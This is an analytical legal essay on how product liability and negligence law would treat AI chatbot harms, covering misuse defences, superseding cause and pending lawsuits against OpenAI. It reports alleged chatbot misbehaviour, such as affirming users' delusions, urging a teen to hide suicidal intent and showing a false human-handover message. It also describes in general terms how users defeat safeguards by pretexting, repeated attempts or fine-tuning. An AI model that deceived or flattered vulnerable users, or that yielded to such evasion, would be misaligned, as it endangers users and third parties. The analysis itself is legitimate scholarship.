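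Jurors in a negligence claim do not have to do this. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1221. Negligence* (2003), they weigh the harm the defendant knew or should have known about against the burden of preventing it. According to the accompanying directions, what the defendant "should have known" includes the duty to inspect or test, so a developer that skipped its tests cannot easily argue that it did not know about the harm.

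How much the disagreement matters depends on what the missing tests would have led to. Suppose they would have revealed that the chatbot agreed with delusions, and another month of training would have fixed it. The retrained chatbot is then the alternative design, and Sharkey's approach works. But if nobody knew how to fix the problem, and a careful developer would have delayed the release or restricted the chatbot to supervised use, the claimant is objecting to the decision to release the model. She could try to call restricted access a different design, but the model would be the same.

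Choi and Ramakrishnan have the better argument in the second case, especially in states that follow the Restatement, where a claim normally fails without an alternative design. The objection is weaker in California, even though Ramakrishnan uses California's jury instruction to illustrate it. Jurors there could still find that the chatbot's risks outweighed its benefits, although they would often find the opposite if the chatbot was widely useful.

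Claimants can often bring both kinds of claim, which reduces the problem. But Ramakrishnan warns that jurors hear the two claims together and that courts do not always allow different results on each. In 1998 a California appeal court held that if the design of a Chevrolet Blazer was not defective, General Motors could not have been negligent in designing it. That rule makes sense for a negligent design claim, but it would be harder to defend if a court used it to dismiss a claim that a developer's staff had carelessly monitored a well-designed chatbot.

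Focusing on the product spares the injured patient from having to find out which engineer skipped which test. If a filter would have prevented her injury at a reasonable cost, the developer can be liable in California no matter how carefully its staff worked. Choi and Ramakrishnan, who both favour negligence, give this advantage less weight.

A negligence claim also needs a standard of good conduct, and Choi admits that attempts to define reasonable software development have had little success. He suggests judging AI developers by the accepted practices of their field, as courts do with doctors. That would expose obviously unacceptable conduct, but it would protect a developer that followed a common bad practice. California's design test gives that developer less protection, because a developer cannot defend its product merely by showing that its competitors did the same.

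### The same test for an accident and a crime

Suppose that 20 of the 40 injuries in the hypothetical happen to patients who trusted a wrong dose, and the other 20 to people whom someone deliberately poisoned with the chatbot's help. Shah and colleagues would call the first group mistakes and the second misuse, and would recommend different precautions for each. If the filter prevents 15 injuries in each group, it still avoids $300 million of harm. The result of the risk-benefit test doesn't change, because none of the five factors in instruction 1204 concerns whether anyone meant to cause harm.

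Intent can still affect this calculation, but only as evidence of how well the alternative design would work. A patient asks once and accepts the answer, while a poisoner may keep rephrasing the question until the filter fails. If the filter prevented 15 of the patients' injuries but only 3 of the poisonings, it would avoid $180 million of harm instead of $300 million. It would still be worth having if it wrongly refused 0.1% of requests, though by a smaller margin.

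The consumer-expectation test does not separate the two groups either. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability* (2025) applies it to products "used or misused" in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Harcourt lost partly because her two-year-old son, who meant no harm, misused the car in a way so unusual that people had no settled expectations about it. An ordinary crime might be easier to foresee than his innocent mistake.

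Both tests would therefore initially treat the patient and the poisoner's victim alike. A developer would need a separate defence to have them treated differently. In California, misuse is a complete defence to a strict liability claim only if the developer proves that it was unforeseeable and the sole cause of the injury.

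## When does a user's misuse excuse the developer?

The misuse defence in product liability depends on what the developer could have foreseen, whatever the user's motives were. Safety researchers use "misuse" mainly to describe those motives, so calling an injury "misuse" in their sense does not by itself give a court a reason to excuse the developer.

### Malice and foreseeability

In law, misuse is any use that the maker did not intend. Standing on a swivel chair to change a light bulb is misuse, and so is throwing the chair at a colleague. *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers (Keenan, Graham and Berglund, 2026), describes a defence that, like California's, covers only unforeseeable misuse. Makers can easily foresee people standing on chairs, so the defence would not cover that use.

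Deliberate misuse can be foreseeable or unforeseeable, and so can innocent misuse:

| | The developer could foresee it | The developer could not foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **The user means harm** | A user asks a chatbot for help breaking into a clinic's computers, which the developer's own tests had shown it could give | A gang gets a story-writing chatbot to hide coded orders for a robbery in bedtime stories |
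| **The user means no harm** | A patient asks a general chatbot for a drug dose, although its terms of use forbid medical questions | A diver plans her decompression stops with a supermarket's recipe chatbot |

Safety researchers would count only the top row as misuse, while the developer's misuse defence is strongest in the right-hand column. Only the gang's coded stories fit both. The patient meant no harm, and the ban on medical questions does not help the developer much, because it suggests the developer expected people to ask them.

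The right-hand column may be nearly empty for a general-purpose chatbot, depending on how broadly a court describes the use. Somebody will almost certainly ask a recipe chatbot about something other than food, but a diver is much less likely to trust it with her life. Ramakrishnan argues that misuse is far harder to foresee for developers of general models than for developers of narrow ones, because general models have so many uses. A claimant could reply that a company selling a tool for almost any purpose should expect almost any use. The 1998 Restatement somewhat favours the developer here, since its comments do not require makers to guard against every conceivable use and abuse.

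### Defect, cause and shares of the blame

The Restatement treats misuse as relevant to several issues rather than as a single defence. Under a comment on section 2, misuse or modification of a product can affect whether the product was defective, whether the defect caused the harm and how a court divides responsibility.

Misuse affects whether a product is defective because a reasonable design takes account of how people actually behave. If a maker should have protected users against a foreseeable mistake, the missing protection is the defect, and the misuse is part of the claimant's case.

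The maker may argue that someone else's later act was a superseding cause, which relieves the maker of liability even if its product was defective. Under section 17, a court may also reduce a claimant's damages if her own carelessness combined with the defect to injure her. State law determines the size of the reduction. Henderson explains that he and Twerski left causation and the claimant's fault largely to local law because other volumes of the third Restatement were due to cover them.

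All three issues came up in *Liriano v. Hobart*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1999. Luis Liriano was 17 and had worked at a grocery store for a week when a meat grinder caught his hand. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but someone had removed it while the store owned the machine. Hobart knew that many buyers removed the guard, yet the grinder carried no warning against using it without one.

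New York law protects a maker from a design claim when someone else substantially modifies a safe product, but not necessarily from a warning claim. Nobody in Liriano's case had meant any harm, but the misuse still defeated his design claim. He won on the warning claim. The jury assigned 5% of the responsibility to Hobart and 95% to the store, and a second jury later found Liriano one-third responsible for his own injury, which reduced what he could recover.

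Another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, reached a different result under Oklahoma law in *Walters v. Materials Transportation Company* (1999). A man who had lost the fingers of his left hand in a blender sued its maker. The maker won because the blender was not unreasonably dangerous unless someone overrode its safety features. Foreseeable carelessness therefore does not guarantee that a claim will succeed. It also matters whether the claimant can identify a protection, or at least a warning, that the maker should have added.

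Each of these arguments could come up in the case of the patient who took the wrong dose. If the developer could have blocked dangerous doses cheaply, the chatbot's design should have allowed for her reliance on it. If the chatbot told her to check the dose with a pharmacist and she ignored that advice, a jury might still reduce her damages.

### The Oklahoma City bomb

When a user commits a crime, the victim is usually someone else, so the user's misconduct is no reason to reduce the victim's damages. The developer instead argues that the crime was a superseding cause, or that the developer had no duty to prevent it.

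In April 1995 a bomb destroyed the Alfred P. Murrah Federal Building in Oklahoma City and killed 168 people. The bombers had mixed fuel oil with ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser. According to *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives, USA, Inc*, Lexplug's summary of the appeal, a man using a false name had bought 4,000 pounds of ammonium nitrate from a farmers' cooperative in Kansas. Victims sued the manufacturer, ICI Explosives, alleging that it had sold explosive-grade ammonium nitrate mislabelled as fertiliser grade, and that additives known to the industry would have made the product useless for the bomb.

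In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives USA, Inc.* (1996), Judge Russell of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Oklahoma dismissed the case before trial. Under Oklahoma law, a later act is a superseding cause if it is independent of the original act, sufficient by itself to cause the harm, and not reasonably foreseeable. Russell held that the Oklahoma City bombing met all three conditions, and that ICI's product had made the crime easier but had not prompted it.

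Foreseeability was the hardest condition to meet. The victims alleged that ICI employees had attended an industry symposium in the early 1970s where a speaker warned that someone could drive a 20-ton lorry load of ammonium nitrate into a town. Russell accepted that, on the facts alleged, ICI could have foreseen the possibility of a bomb somewhere in the United States. He thought this was not enough, partly because the product was labelled as fertiliser and sold to farmers in a small town. This is a weak point in the ruling, because it let ICI benefit from the alleged mislabelling when the victims' complaint was that ICI had put an explosive on the fertiliser market.

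The victims also relied on section 449 of the 1965 Restatement, under which a crime does not excuse the carelessness that made it likely. But they first had to show that ICI had been careless. Russell thought the risk of a bombing was so slight that a reasonable company would have disregarded it, so section 449 could not help them.

A user's malice can therefore matter in law, because it bears on what a company should have expected. Recreation Law's *Restatement 2d of Torts, § 302* (2020) reproduces a rule that an act can be negligent because of what a third person will foreseeably do. A comment on a related section, which Russell quoted, adds that people normally have much less reason to expect intentional harm than carelessness, and may usually assume that nobody will commit a crime.

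The federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 1998. According to Lexplug, Judge Ebel reasoned that few terrorists had succeeded with ammonium nitrate and that only a small number of people could carry out such a complex crime. A year later, in the Third Circuit's *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al*, fertiliser makers also defeated a suit over the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. Quimbee's *Port Authority of New York & New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp* explains that they had sold their products in a raw form that was not dangerous in itself.

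Ebel's point about complexity is less helpful to an AI developer. If few people can plan a serious cyberattack, a developer has less reason to expect one, unless its product gives users the missing skill. A developer whose tests show that its model can guide a novice through an attack has good reason to expect more people to try.

WLF's *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1997) describes the outcome as protecting manufacturers from liability for crimes committed with their products "under most circumstances". WLF is a legal group that had filed a brief supporting ICI. Its description is broader than the ruling, in which the court applied Oklahoma's test to an unusual crime. A court could apply the same test to a common kind of ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, and find the attack foreseeable.

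### What would a farmer expect?

The victims' product claim failed for a separate reason. Oklahoma used a version of the consumer-expectation test, and Ebel held that the victims had not alleged that the ammonium nitrate fell short of the safety that a farmer, its ordinary buyer, would expect. The product was not defective merely because a safer formula was available.

The victims were people in the federal building, not farmers who had bought fertiliser. Ramakrishnan objects that the court considered the wrong person's expectations. A product can be safe for its buyers and still be dangerous to everyone else, because a criminal can buy it too.

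Similar reasoning about a chatbot would give odd results. An office worker who uses one to write emails is in no danger from its ability to plan a cyberattack, and may not even know about it. If only her expectations mattered, the chatbot would pass the test even if other users attacked many clinics with it.

The decision matters less in states that have dropped or restricted the consumer-expectation test. But Ramakrishnan warns that the focus on consumers can influence even how courts decide negligence claims. He notes that under European law, by contrast, the test is the safety that "a person" is entitled to expect, whether or not that person is a customer.

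Gun cases raise the same problem more starkly, because guns and bullets are meant to cause injury. In *McCarthy v. Olin Corp.* (1997), victims of a mass shooting on a New York commuter train sued the maker of the gunman's bullets, which expanded on impact and caused worse wounds. A federal appeals court rejected the design claim because the bullets had expanded as the maker intended. It also rejected the negligence claim, holding that the maker had no duty to protect the victims from the gunman.

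A developer could try to extend this argument to a model built to find security flaws. An attacker uses such a model much as a security tester would, but without permission to enter the network. Safety researchers would call this deliberate misuse, but it might not be product misuse in a mechanical sense. The argument is weaker for a general chatbot, because the developer can make it refuse to attack real systems and still sell a useful product, whereas a bullet maker can't produce a bullet that wounds only in self-defence.

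In 2005 Congress barred most lawsuits against gun makers and sellers over crimes committed with their products. One exception covers companies that knowingly break laws on how they sell or market guns. Connecticut's highest court relied on this exception in 2019 when it let families of children killed at Sandy Hook Elementary School sue over the marketing of the killer's rifle. The statute does not cover AI, but van der Merwe and colleagues expect states to differ over the misuse of AI much as they have over gun makers' liability for mass shootings.

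### Help with a cyberattack

Suppose a man with no technical training decides to extort money from a clinic. A chatbot helps him write software that locks the clinic's computers. Doctors can't open the records of a patient who has never used the chatbot, and she suffers a serious injury because they treat her too late.

The patient has an advantage over many victims of cyberattacks because she suffered a physical injury. If the attacker had only stolen money from a bank customer, the limits on suing for purely economic losses might apply to the customer's claim. The patient must still show that the developer should have done something differently and that this would probably have prevented her injury. Her chances depend mainly on what the attacker learned from the chatbot, what safeguards it had and what the developer could have noticed.

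#### A useful skill or a dangerous one

If the chatbot only taught the man to program, the patient should probably lose. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns to hack into a cryptocurrency wallet. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should be liable merely for releasing it. Courts have similarly held that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences, even though it is foreseeable that some buyers will drive badly.

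The patient would also struggle to propose a safer design. A chatbot cannot teach programming only to people who will never misuse it, and making it a worse teacher would harm many honest students. In this version, the claim fails because neither the chatbot's design nor the decision to release it was unreasonable, so the court need not decide whether the attack was a superseding cause.

Her case is much stronger if the chatbot found a flaw in the clinic's network, wrote the code to exploit it and planned each step. Many abilities fall between the two, such as finding flaws in simple programs or in complicated ones. Ramakrishnan thinks they differ mainly in how much harm people can expect from them, so a developer must take more care and have a better justification as the danger grows. He prefers negligence partly because it can account for differences of degree, whereas a special rule for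 dangerous abilities would need a sharp boundary.

The dangerous ability may also be valuable to the clinic's own security staff, who would like to find flaws before criminals do. Ramakrishnan cites a US government cybersecurity agency's view that published security tools generally help defenders more than attackers, but he considers AI's effect on that balance an open question. A developer would need evidence about its own model, since a model that finds flaws much faster than clinics can repair them might help attackers more.

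The patient can answer that the developer did not have to give everyone the same access. Ramakrishnan reports that OpenAI has offered identity checks for people who want to use its models for risky cybersecurity work, while Anthropic released a model that passed some queries to a less capable one. The patient can point to either practice as a feasible alternative to an unrestricted chatbot.

#### Safeguards missing or defeated

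If the developer released a dangerous model without reasonably effective safeguards, the case resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' computer worm example, in which such safeguards would have stopped the criminal. That last condition matters because a patient may be unable to prove that the missing safeguards made a difference if the attacker could easily have used another company's model.

Other companies' conduct can also be evidence of carelessness. Courts give considerable weight to industry practice, according to a 2024 RAND primer by Ramakrishnan and two co-authors, whose findings are reprinted in barnoldlaw's *AI Liability* (2024). If most developers block requests for ransomware and this one did not, the patient has strong evidence of negligence. According to the primer, most American courts also hold a defendant liable for carelessly enabling someone else to cause reasonably foreseeable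 harm, though some require the harm to be especially foreseeable.

The developer may argue that a new kind of attack was unforeseeable because nothing like it had happened before. Van der Merwe and colleagues expect experts' public warnings and the companies' own statements about misuse to count against that argument. They also admit that courts sometimes call an injury unforeseeable when their real reason for denying liability is that it seems unfair. Ramakrishnan co-wrote both their article and the primer, so the article is not independent support for the primer.

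Suppose the developer did install a safeguard, and the man defeated it by pretending to be the clinic's security manager. The safeguard suggests that the developer foresaw such attacks, which makes it harder to call the crime a superseding cause. But it also suggests that the developer took care. The safeguard's failure doesn't by itself show carelessness, so the patient must explain what else a reasonable company would have done.

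One argument against excusing the developer is that a reasonable company would have planned for users who keep trying. Suppose a safeguard refuses 95% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. A user who makes 50 attempts has a 92% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.95<sup>50</sup>). If the developer suspends the account after five refusals, the chance falls to about 23% (1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup>). These figures are only illustrative, because real attackers learn from each refusal and can open new accounts. Still, a developer that allowed unlimited attempts could not rely on a 95% refusal rate as proof of care.

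Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a user who tricks a model into giving instructions for a chemical weapon by claiming to need them for defence. A reasonable person might have believed the story, but the developer could still have been careless if it had no separate system to detect the malicious pattern in the user's requests.

#### Warning signs

In *Gaines-Tabb*, Russell stressed that ICI had no reason to know that any of the cooperative's customers had criminal tendencies. A chatbot developer may know much more about its users. If the man had named the clinic and asked how large a ransom it could afford and how to avoid the police, the developer could hardly compare itself to a company selling fertiliser through a distant shop.

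The patient might invoke negligent entrustment, a rule about giving a dangerous thing to someone likely to misuse it. The classic example is lending a car to an incompetent driver. In an opinion on Justia, a North Dakota court was prepared to apply the rule to movable goods other than motor vehicles. Access to a website is not obviously a movable good, so a court might prefer to treat the warning signs as ordinary evidence of negligence.

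The messages can still count against the developer even if it never read them, because entrustment covers what a supplier should have known as well as what it did know. If only actual knowledge mattered, a developer could protect itself by never looking for suspicious users. But requiring developers to investigate every alarming phrase would burden novelists and security researchers and subject ordinary conversations to much closer surveillance. The patient's argument is strongest when the signs were obvious and other companies routinely looked for them.

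#### Who pays?

Even if the patient wins, the jury may put most of the blame on the attacker. Suppose it awards her $10 million and assigns 90% of the responsibility to the attacker, who has no money, and 10% to the developer. She collects $1 million in a state where each wrongdoer pays only its own share, or the full $10 million if the developer is also liable for the attacker's share.

States differ on how to divide liability. The American Law Institute, in a separate Restatement on the subject published in 2000, favours full liability for a defendant who failed to protect someone from the specific risk of an intentional wrong, for reasons similar to those behind section 449. For victims of deliberate misuse, how liability is divided may matter as much as whether the developer is liable at all.

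### When another company retrains the model

Sometimes another company changes the model before it reaches the user, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further for a particular purpose). Keenan and colleagues describe a defence of material alteration, which applies if the product materially changed after it left the maker's control and the change caused the injury.

Ramakrishnan gives the example of a university that obtains a model's weights and carelessly fine-tunes the model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. He thinks the university may be liable but doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Courts have been similarly reluctant to blame the maker of a sound component for a defective finished product, partly because the maker could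 not insure against every use of its component.

The university's mistake counts as an accident in AI safety and as a modification under product liability law. If a company instead removes a model's safeguards to sell hacking tools, safety researchers would call the result deliberate misuse, but the original developer can raise the same modification defence.

Courts disagree about whether a foreseeable modification protects the original maker. In *Jones v. Ryobi* (1994), an employer had removed the guard from a printing press and disabled the switch that stopped the press when the guard was open. The press crushed an employee's hand. A federal appeals court applying Missouri law ruled for the maker and the seller because a third party had made a safe product unsafe. The court said it did not matter whether they could have foreseen the change. *Liriano* shows that a warning claim may survive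 in another state.

Under the Missouri rule, a developer that published a model with good safeguards would have a strong defence to a design claim if someone else retrained the model to remove them. Elsewhere, a claimant could argue that a design is reasonable only if its safeguards are reasonably hard to remove. She would need to show that a more durable safeguard existed, which may be difficult when anyone can download and retrain the model. Ramakrishnan is unsure that the law should help claimants in such cases, because liability might make publishing weights too expensive.

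A warning might be easier to propose. Further training can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. A hospital that retrains a chatbot on medical records might not realise that it has also made the chatbot more willing to write ransomware. A developer that knew of this effect could tell customers to retest the safeguards after any further training. This would be useful to the hospital but not to a criminal, who wants the safeguards gone.

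The alteration defence fits less well when the developer keeps the model on its own computers and lets customers fine-tune it there. The model has changed but never left the developer's control, so the developer can inspect the customer's training data, test the new version and refuse to run it. If the retrained model then helps someone attack a clinic, the developer will find it harder to blame the customer alone.

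## What do the chatbot lawsuits show about the line between accident and misuse?

Since August 2025, injured users, bereaved families and nine US states have sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. The private plaintiffs mostly describe a badly designed product, while OpenAI has blamed one user's death partly on his own misuse. Most of these accounts are still allegations. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families who were still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

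### A teenager who confided in ChatGPT

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide in April 2025, and that August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *First Amended Complaint* by their lawyers, Edelson PC, alleges that the chatbot became Adam's closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

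The parents blame the death on "deliberate design choices" rather than a glitch. They point to two changes to OpenAI's rules for its models. When ChatGPT came out in 2022, it refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI told its models to make users who raised the subject feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, it took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and told the models to take extra care instead. Adam's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. That timing fits the parents' account, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used the chatbot more under any rules.

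This history helps the parents' design claim because the safer alternative they propose is OpenAI's own earlier rule. They add that ChatGPT still refused requests that would infringe copyright, so OpenAI knew how to make it refuse. OpenAI could accept that refusals were feasible and still deny that they were safer, since a blunt refusal might leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. The parents also cite a group of clinicians who recommended a third approach, in which ChatGPT would immediately tell the user that it is not human and direct him to someone who can help. Experts could rerun Adam's conversations under each rule, but that would not show what he would have done afterwards.

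The parents say ChatGPT's design fails both of California's tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, they argue partly that people expect safety features to keep working during normal use. OpenAI had said that ChatGPT's safeguards can degrade in long conversations, which sounds like a malfunction. The parents rely on that degradation, although they call OpenAI's talk of it a distraction from the rule change. They also allege that OpenAI removed a safeguard on purpose, which is a design choice. They do not claim a manufacturing defect, because such a claim would be hard to combine with their allegation that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed".

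Even if every allegation is true, Adam's death could still be an accident in the AI safety sense, because OpenAI may have intended longer conversations without intending anyone to die. The parents' lawyers reject the word "glitch" because it seems to excuse the people who made the decisions, which is much the same reason Krueger dislikes "accident".

The families accuse OpenAI of almost every degree of fault. Adam's parents bring strict liability claims, which require no carelessness, alongside negligence claims in which they allege "conscious disregard" of the risk to vulnerable users. The parents of Zane Shamblin, another user who died by suicide, go further. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that OpenAI deliberately encouraged suicide by designing ChatGPT to stay engaged with suicidal users, and that it showed their son a false message about handing him over to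 a human. A company can deliberately design a chatbot to keep talking without wanting a user to die, so the claim of deliberate encouragement may depend on what exactly OpenAI must have intended to be liable.

Matthew Bergman, a lawyer involved in the litigation, calls the design decisions reckless, as The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports. The schemes of Amodei, Shah, Slattery and their colleagues have no category for this degree of fault. In these suits, recklessness may be the most natural description of the plaintiffs' allegation that OpenAI knew of a danger and went ahead.

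### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI replied in November 2025 that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The company added that its terms of use forbade asking for advice about self-harm.

"Unforeseeable" matters most in that list because California's misuse defence depends on whether the use was foreseeable. The ban on asking about self-harm does not help OpenAI much here, for the same reason that a ban on medical questions would not help against the patient who took the wrong dose. The parents also allege that OpenAI's own moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. If so, OpenAI will struggle to argue that his use was unforeseeable.

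OpenAI's argument about causation is more substantial. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's position that ChatGPT did not cause Adam Raine's death. OpenAI says Adam told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also says he told ChatGPT that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). His parents need to show only that the design was a substantial factor in his death, so other causes do not automatically defeat their claim. But a jury might decide that he would have died anyway.

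The 100 referrals could help either side. They are evidence that OpenAI had built in a precaution and that it often worked. They also suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and continued the conversation. Combining the two sides' figures gives roughly one referral for every four flagged messages, though the sides may have counted differently.

OpenAI also cites a term in which users agree not to rely on ChatGPT as their only source of truth or factual information. That term suits a case about a wrong drug dose much better than this one. The parents mainly complain that the chatbot encouraged and isolated their son, which it could have done without telling him anything false.

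Asking a chatbot for help with suicide could count as misuse under Shah and colleagues' definition, which does not require the victim to be someone else. But the precautions they recommend against misuse are mainly meant for people who threaten others, while a suicidal teenager needs a chatbot that recognises distress and responds well. This death therefore fits better under misalignment or mistakes.

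The public has seen only part of the evidence. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by mid-December the parents had chosen to keep only some of them secret. Jurors may therefore read a very different conversation from the one either side has described.

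### The chatbot that agrees with a delusion

The same kind of conversation can end with the user attacking someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions for weeks. In December 2025, First County Bank sued OpenAI in a California state court on behalf of his mother's estate. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court.

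The dispute is easier to follow in a simpler case. Suppose a man believes that his brother is plotting against him, and a public chatbot praises his insight and agrees that a missed phone call and a new lock on his brother's door are part of the plot. After six weeks of this, the man attacks his brother, who survives and sues the developer.

The brother would call the chatbot's behaviour a design defect. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs made the same argument when they asked the Superior Court to handle their suits together. They said ChatGPT mirrors users' beliefs, fails to challenge distorted ones, stores intimate details and is available at any hour. Each feature might be harmless or even useful on its own, but together they would let a person who is becoming paranoid discuss every suspicion, at any hour, with a chatbot that stores them all.

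The developer could call the same events misuse. It might say that it built the chatbot for ordinary tasks and that its terms forbade using it in place of a psychiatrist. It might also argue that the attack was a superseding cause. The man's conversations would still not be deliberate misuse in the safety sense, because he was looking for someone who would believe him and was not using the chatbot to hurt anyone.

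A safety researcher might call the chatbot's behaviour misalignment. According to The Decoder, one OpenAI developer described GPT-4o as "insufficiently aligned", which supports the label, but a passing remark about a model does not establish what happened in any particular conversation. Suppose training on users' ratings taught the chatbot that people rate agreement highly. If it also detected signs that the man was deluded and agreed with him anyway, Shah and colleagues would call this misalignment. If he had described the plot so plausibly that nothing suggested a delusion, they would call it a mistake.

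All three labels could be partly right, and they conflict only if someone treats one of them as a full account of who should pay. The model may be misaligned because the developer chose a bad training method, and that choice may make the design defective. A jury could accept both points and still assign much of the responsibility to the man who carried out the attack.

Calling the behaviour misalignment places the fault in the chatbot and not just in the man who used it, but that doesn't always help the brother. If the developer can show that nobody knew how to train the tendency away, the brother can't rely on better training, the most obvious safer design. He would do better to propose something simpler, such as ending a conversation once the user starts to describe a relative as an enemy. That rule would also cut off people with real reasons to fear their relatives, so he would need evidence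 on how often that happened.

The superseding-cause argument may be weaker here than in *Gaines-Tabb*, where the judge thought that the fertiliser had not prompted the bombing. The brother alleges that the chatbot helped supply the motive. If jurors believe him, they can hardly treat the attack as independent of the chatbot. Other states, however, need not apply Oklahoma's test.

The developer's best reply is that the man believed in the plot before he mentioned it to the chatbot. Real plaintiffs differ on this point. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group, has filed suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works alleging that months of ChatGPT conversations caused psychosis. In Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*, a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he already had. His claim may be easier to believe, but it is harder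 to determine how much of the harm the chatbot added. Chat logs would help by showing whether the user or the chatbot first introduced each idea, though they would not show what the user believed before he started typing.

The two Soelberg suits involve the same conversations but can lead to quite different legal arguments. Nobody could accuse the mother of misusing ChatGPT if she was not the one talking to it, so OpenAI would have to blame her son. His own estate could receive less in damages or lose its claim because he did the killing. Shah and colleagues would need to classify the chatbot's behaviour only once for both suits.

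### What could OpenAI have known?

A widow suing over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. If she is right, safety researchers would readily call his use of ChatGPT deliberate misuse.

OpenAI's defence relies on more than the gunman's malice. In September 2026 it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The following month the widow argued that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

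The strength of the first argument depends on what the gunman wrote. If he asked only the kind of questions thousands of students ask, no reasonable reviewer would have singled him out. If he named a target and a date, OpenAI had the kind of warning that the fertiliser maker lacked. Software can scan every message, and OpenAI already uses it to flag some of them.

A warning defect is a poor fit for this kind of attack because a notice on ChatGPT's screen would not have warned a victim who was not looking at it. To prevent a shooting, OpenAI would probably have had to alert the police or the university about a user, which is closer to a duty to protect people from a dangerous person than to a duty to label a dangerous product.

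A stalking case from April 2026 illustrates the question of knowledge. An anonymous woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend, who had recently left a mental health facility, would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first heard of the situation, and she sued the next day. Her lawyer, Jay Edelson, accused OpenAI of refusing to act for months. A San Francisco judge kept the account blocked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

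The two sides dispute when OpenAI learned of the danger, which emails and support records may settle. Once a victim has told the company who the user is and what the threat is, it can no longer say it could not have known. In the Florida widow's case, the gunman's own messages may be the only comparable warning the company had.

### Bad advice about a medical emergency

Some suits involve neither violence nor suicide. In July 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI in a California court over inaccurate medical advice that ChatGPT often mixed with spiritual guidance. He says the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung's arteries, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

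This looks like an ordinary mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, like the case of the patient who took the wrong dose. But the spiritual guidance makes it harder to classify. If ChatGPT had learned to reassure him in whatever terms he found most persuasive, even when his symptoms called for a doctor, the case would be closer to misalignment. His lawyer could allege a design defect under either reading.

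OpenAI's term against relying on ChatGPT as the only source of truth has more force here than in *Raine*, because the pastor did rely on it for facts. He also has a causation problem that the patient doesn't have, because she took a dose that the chatbot gave her. He failed to see a doctor in time, so he must show that a better answer would have sent him to hospital sooner and that earlier treatment would have made a difference.

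The parents in the epilepsy case allege that ChatGPT was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360. That allegation could undermine a product claim, because doctors provide a service. OpenAI argues in the California cases that ChatGPT is a service too, which would put it outside strict product liability. The comparison with a doctor is more useful in a negligence claim, where a jury could consider how careful someone offering medical advice should be.

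### Nine states and a broken promise

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded safety claims about products that were in fact harmful. This is a consumer protection theory, which depends on what the company told the public. A second charge is that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent. In Montana, for example, that charge is based on state privacy law.

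Florida had sued over similar concerns in June, in a suit that also names Altman. *Why Regulate Chatbots?* (Calvert, 2026), a commentary published six weeks before the eight states sued, says Florida's suit probably offers a template for other plaintiffs.

The eight states list suicides, violence, delusions and dangerous medical advice as examples of harm. Safety researchers would put these in several categories, and a product liability lawyer would need a separate theory of causation for each. In a claim about false promises, all of them are evidence that ChatGPT was less safe than OpenAI said, so the states don't need to classify each harm as accident or misuse. Misuse can even help their case. They complain that users can easily get around some of ChatGPT's guardrails, and every user who does so makes a promise of safety look less reliable.

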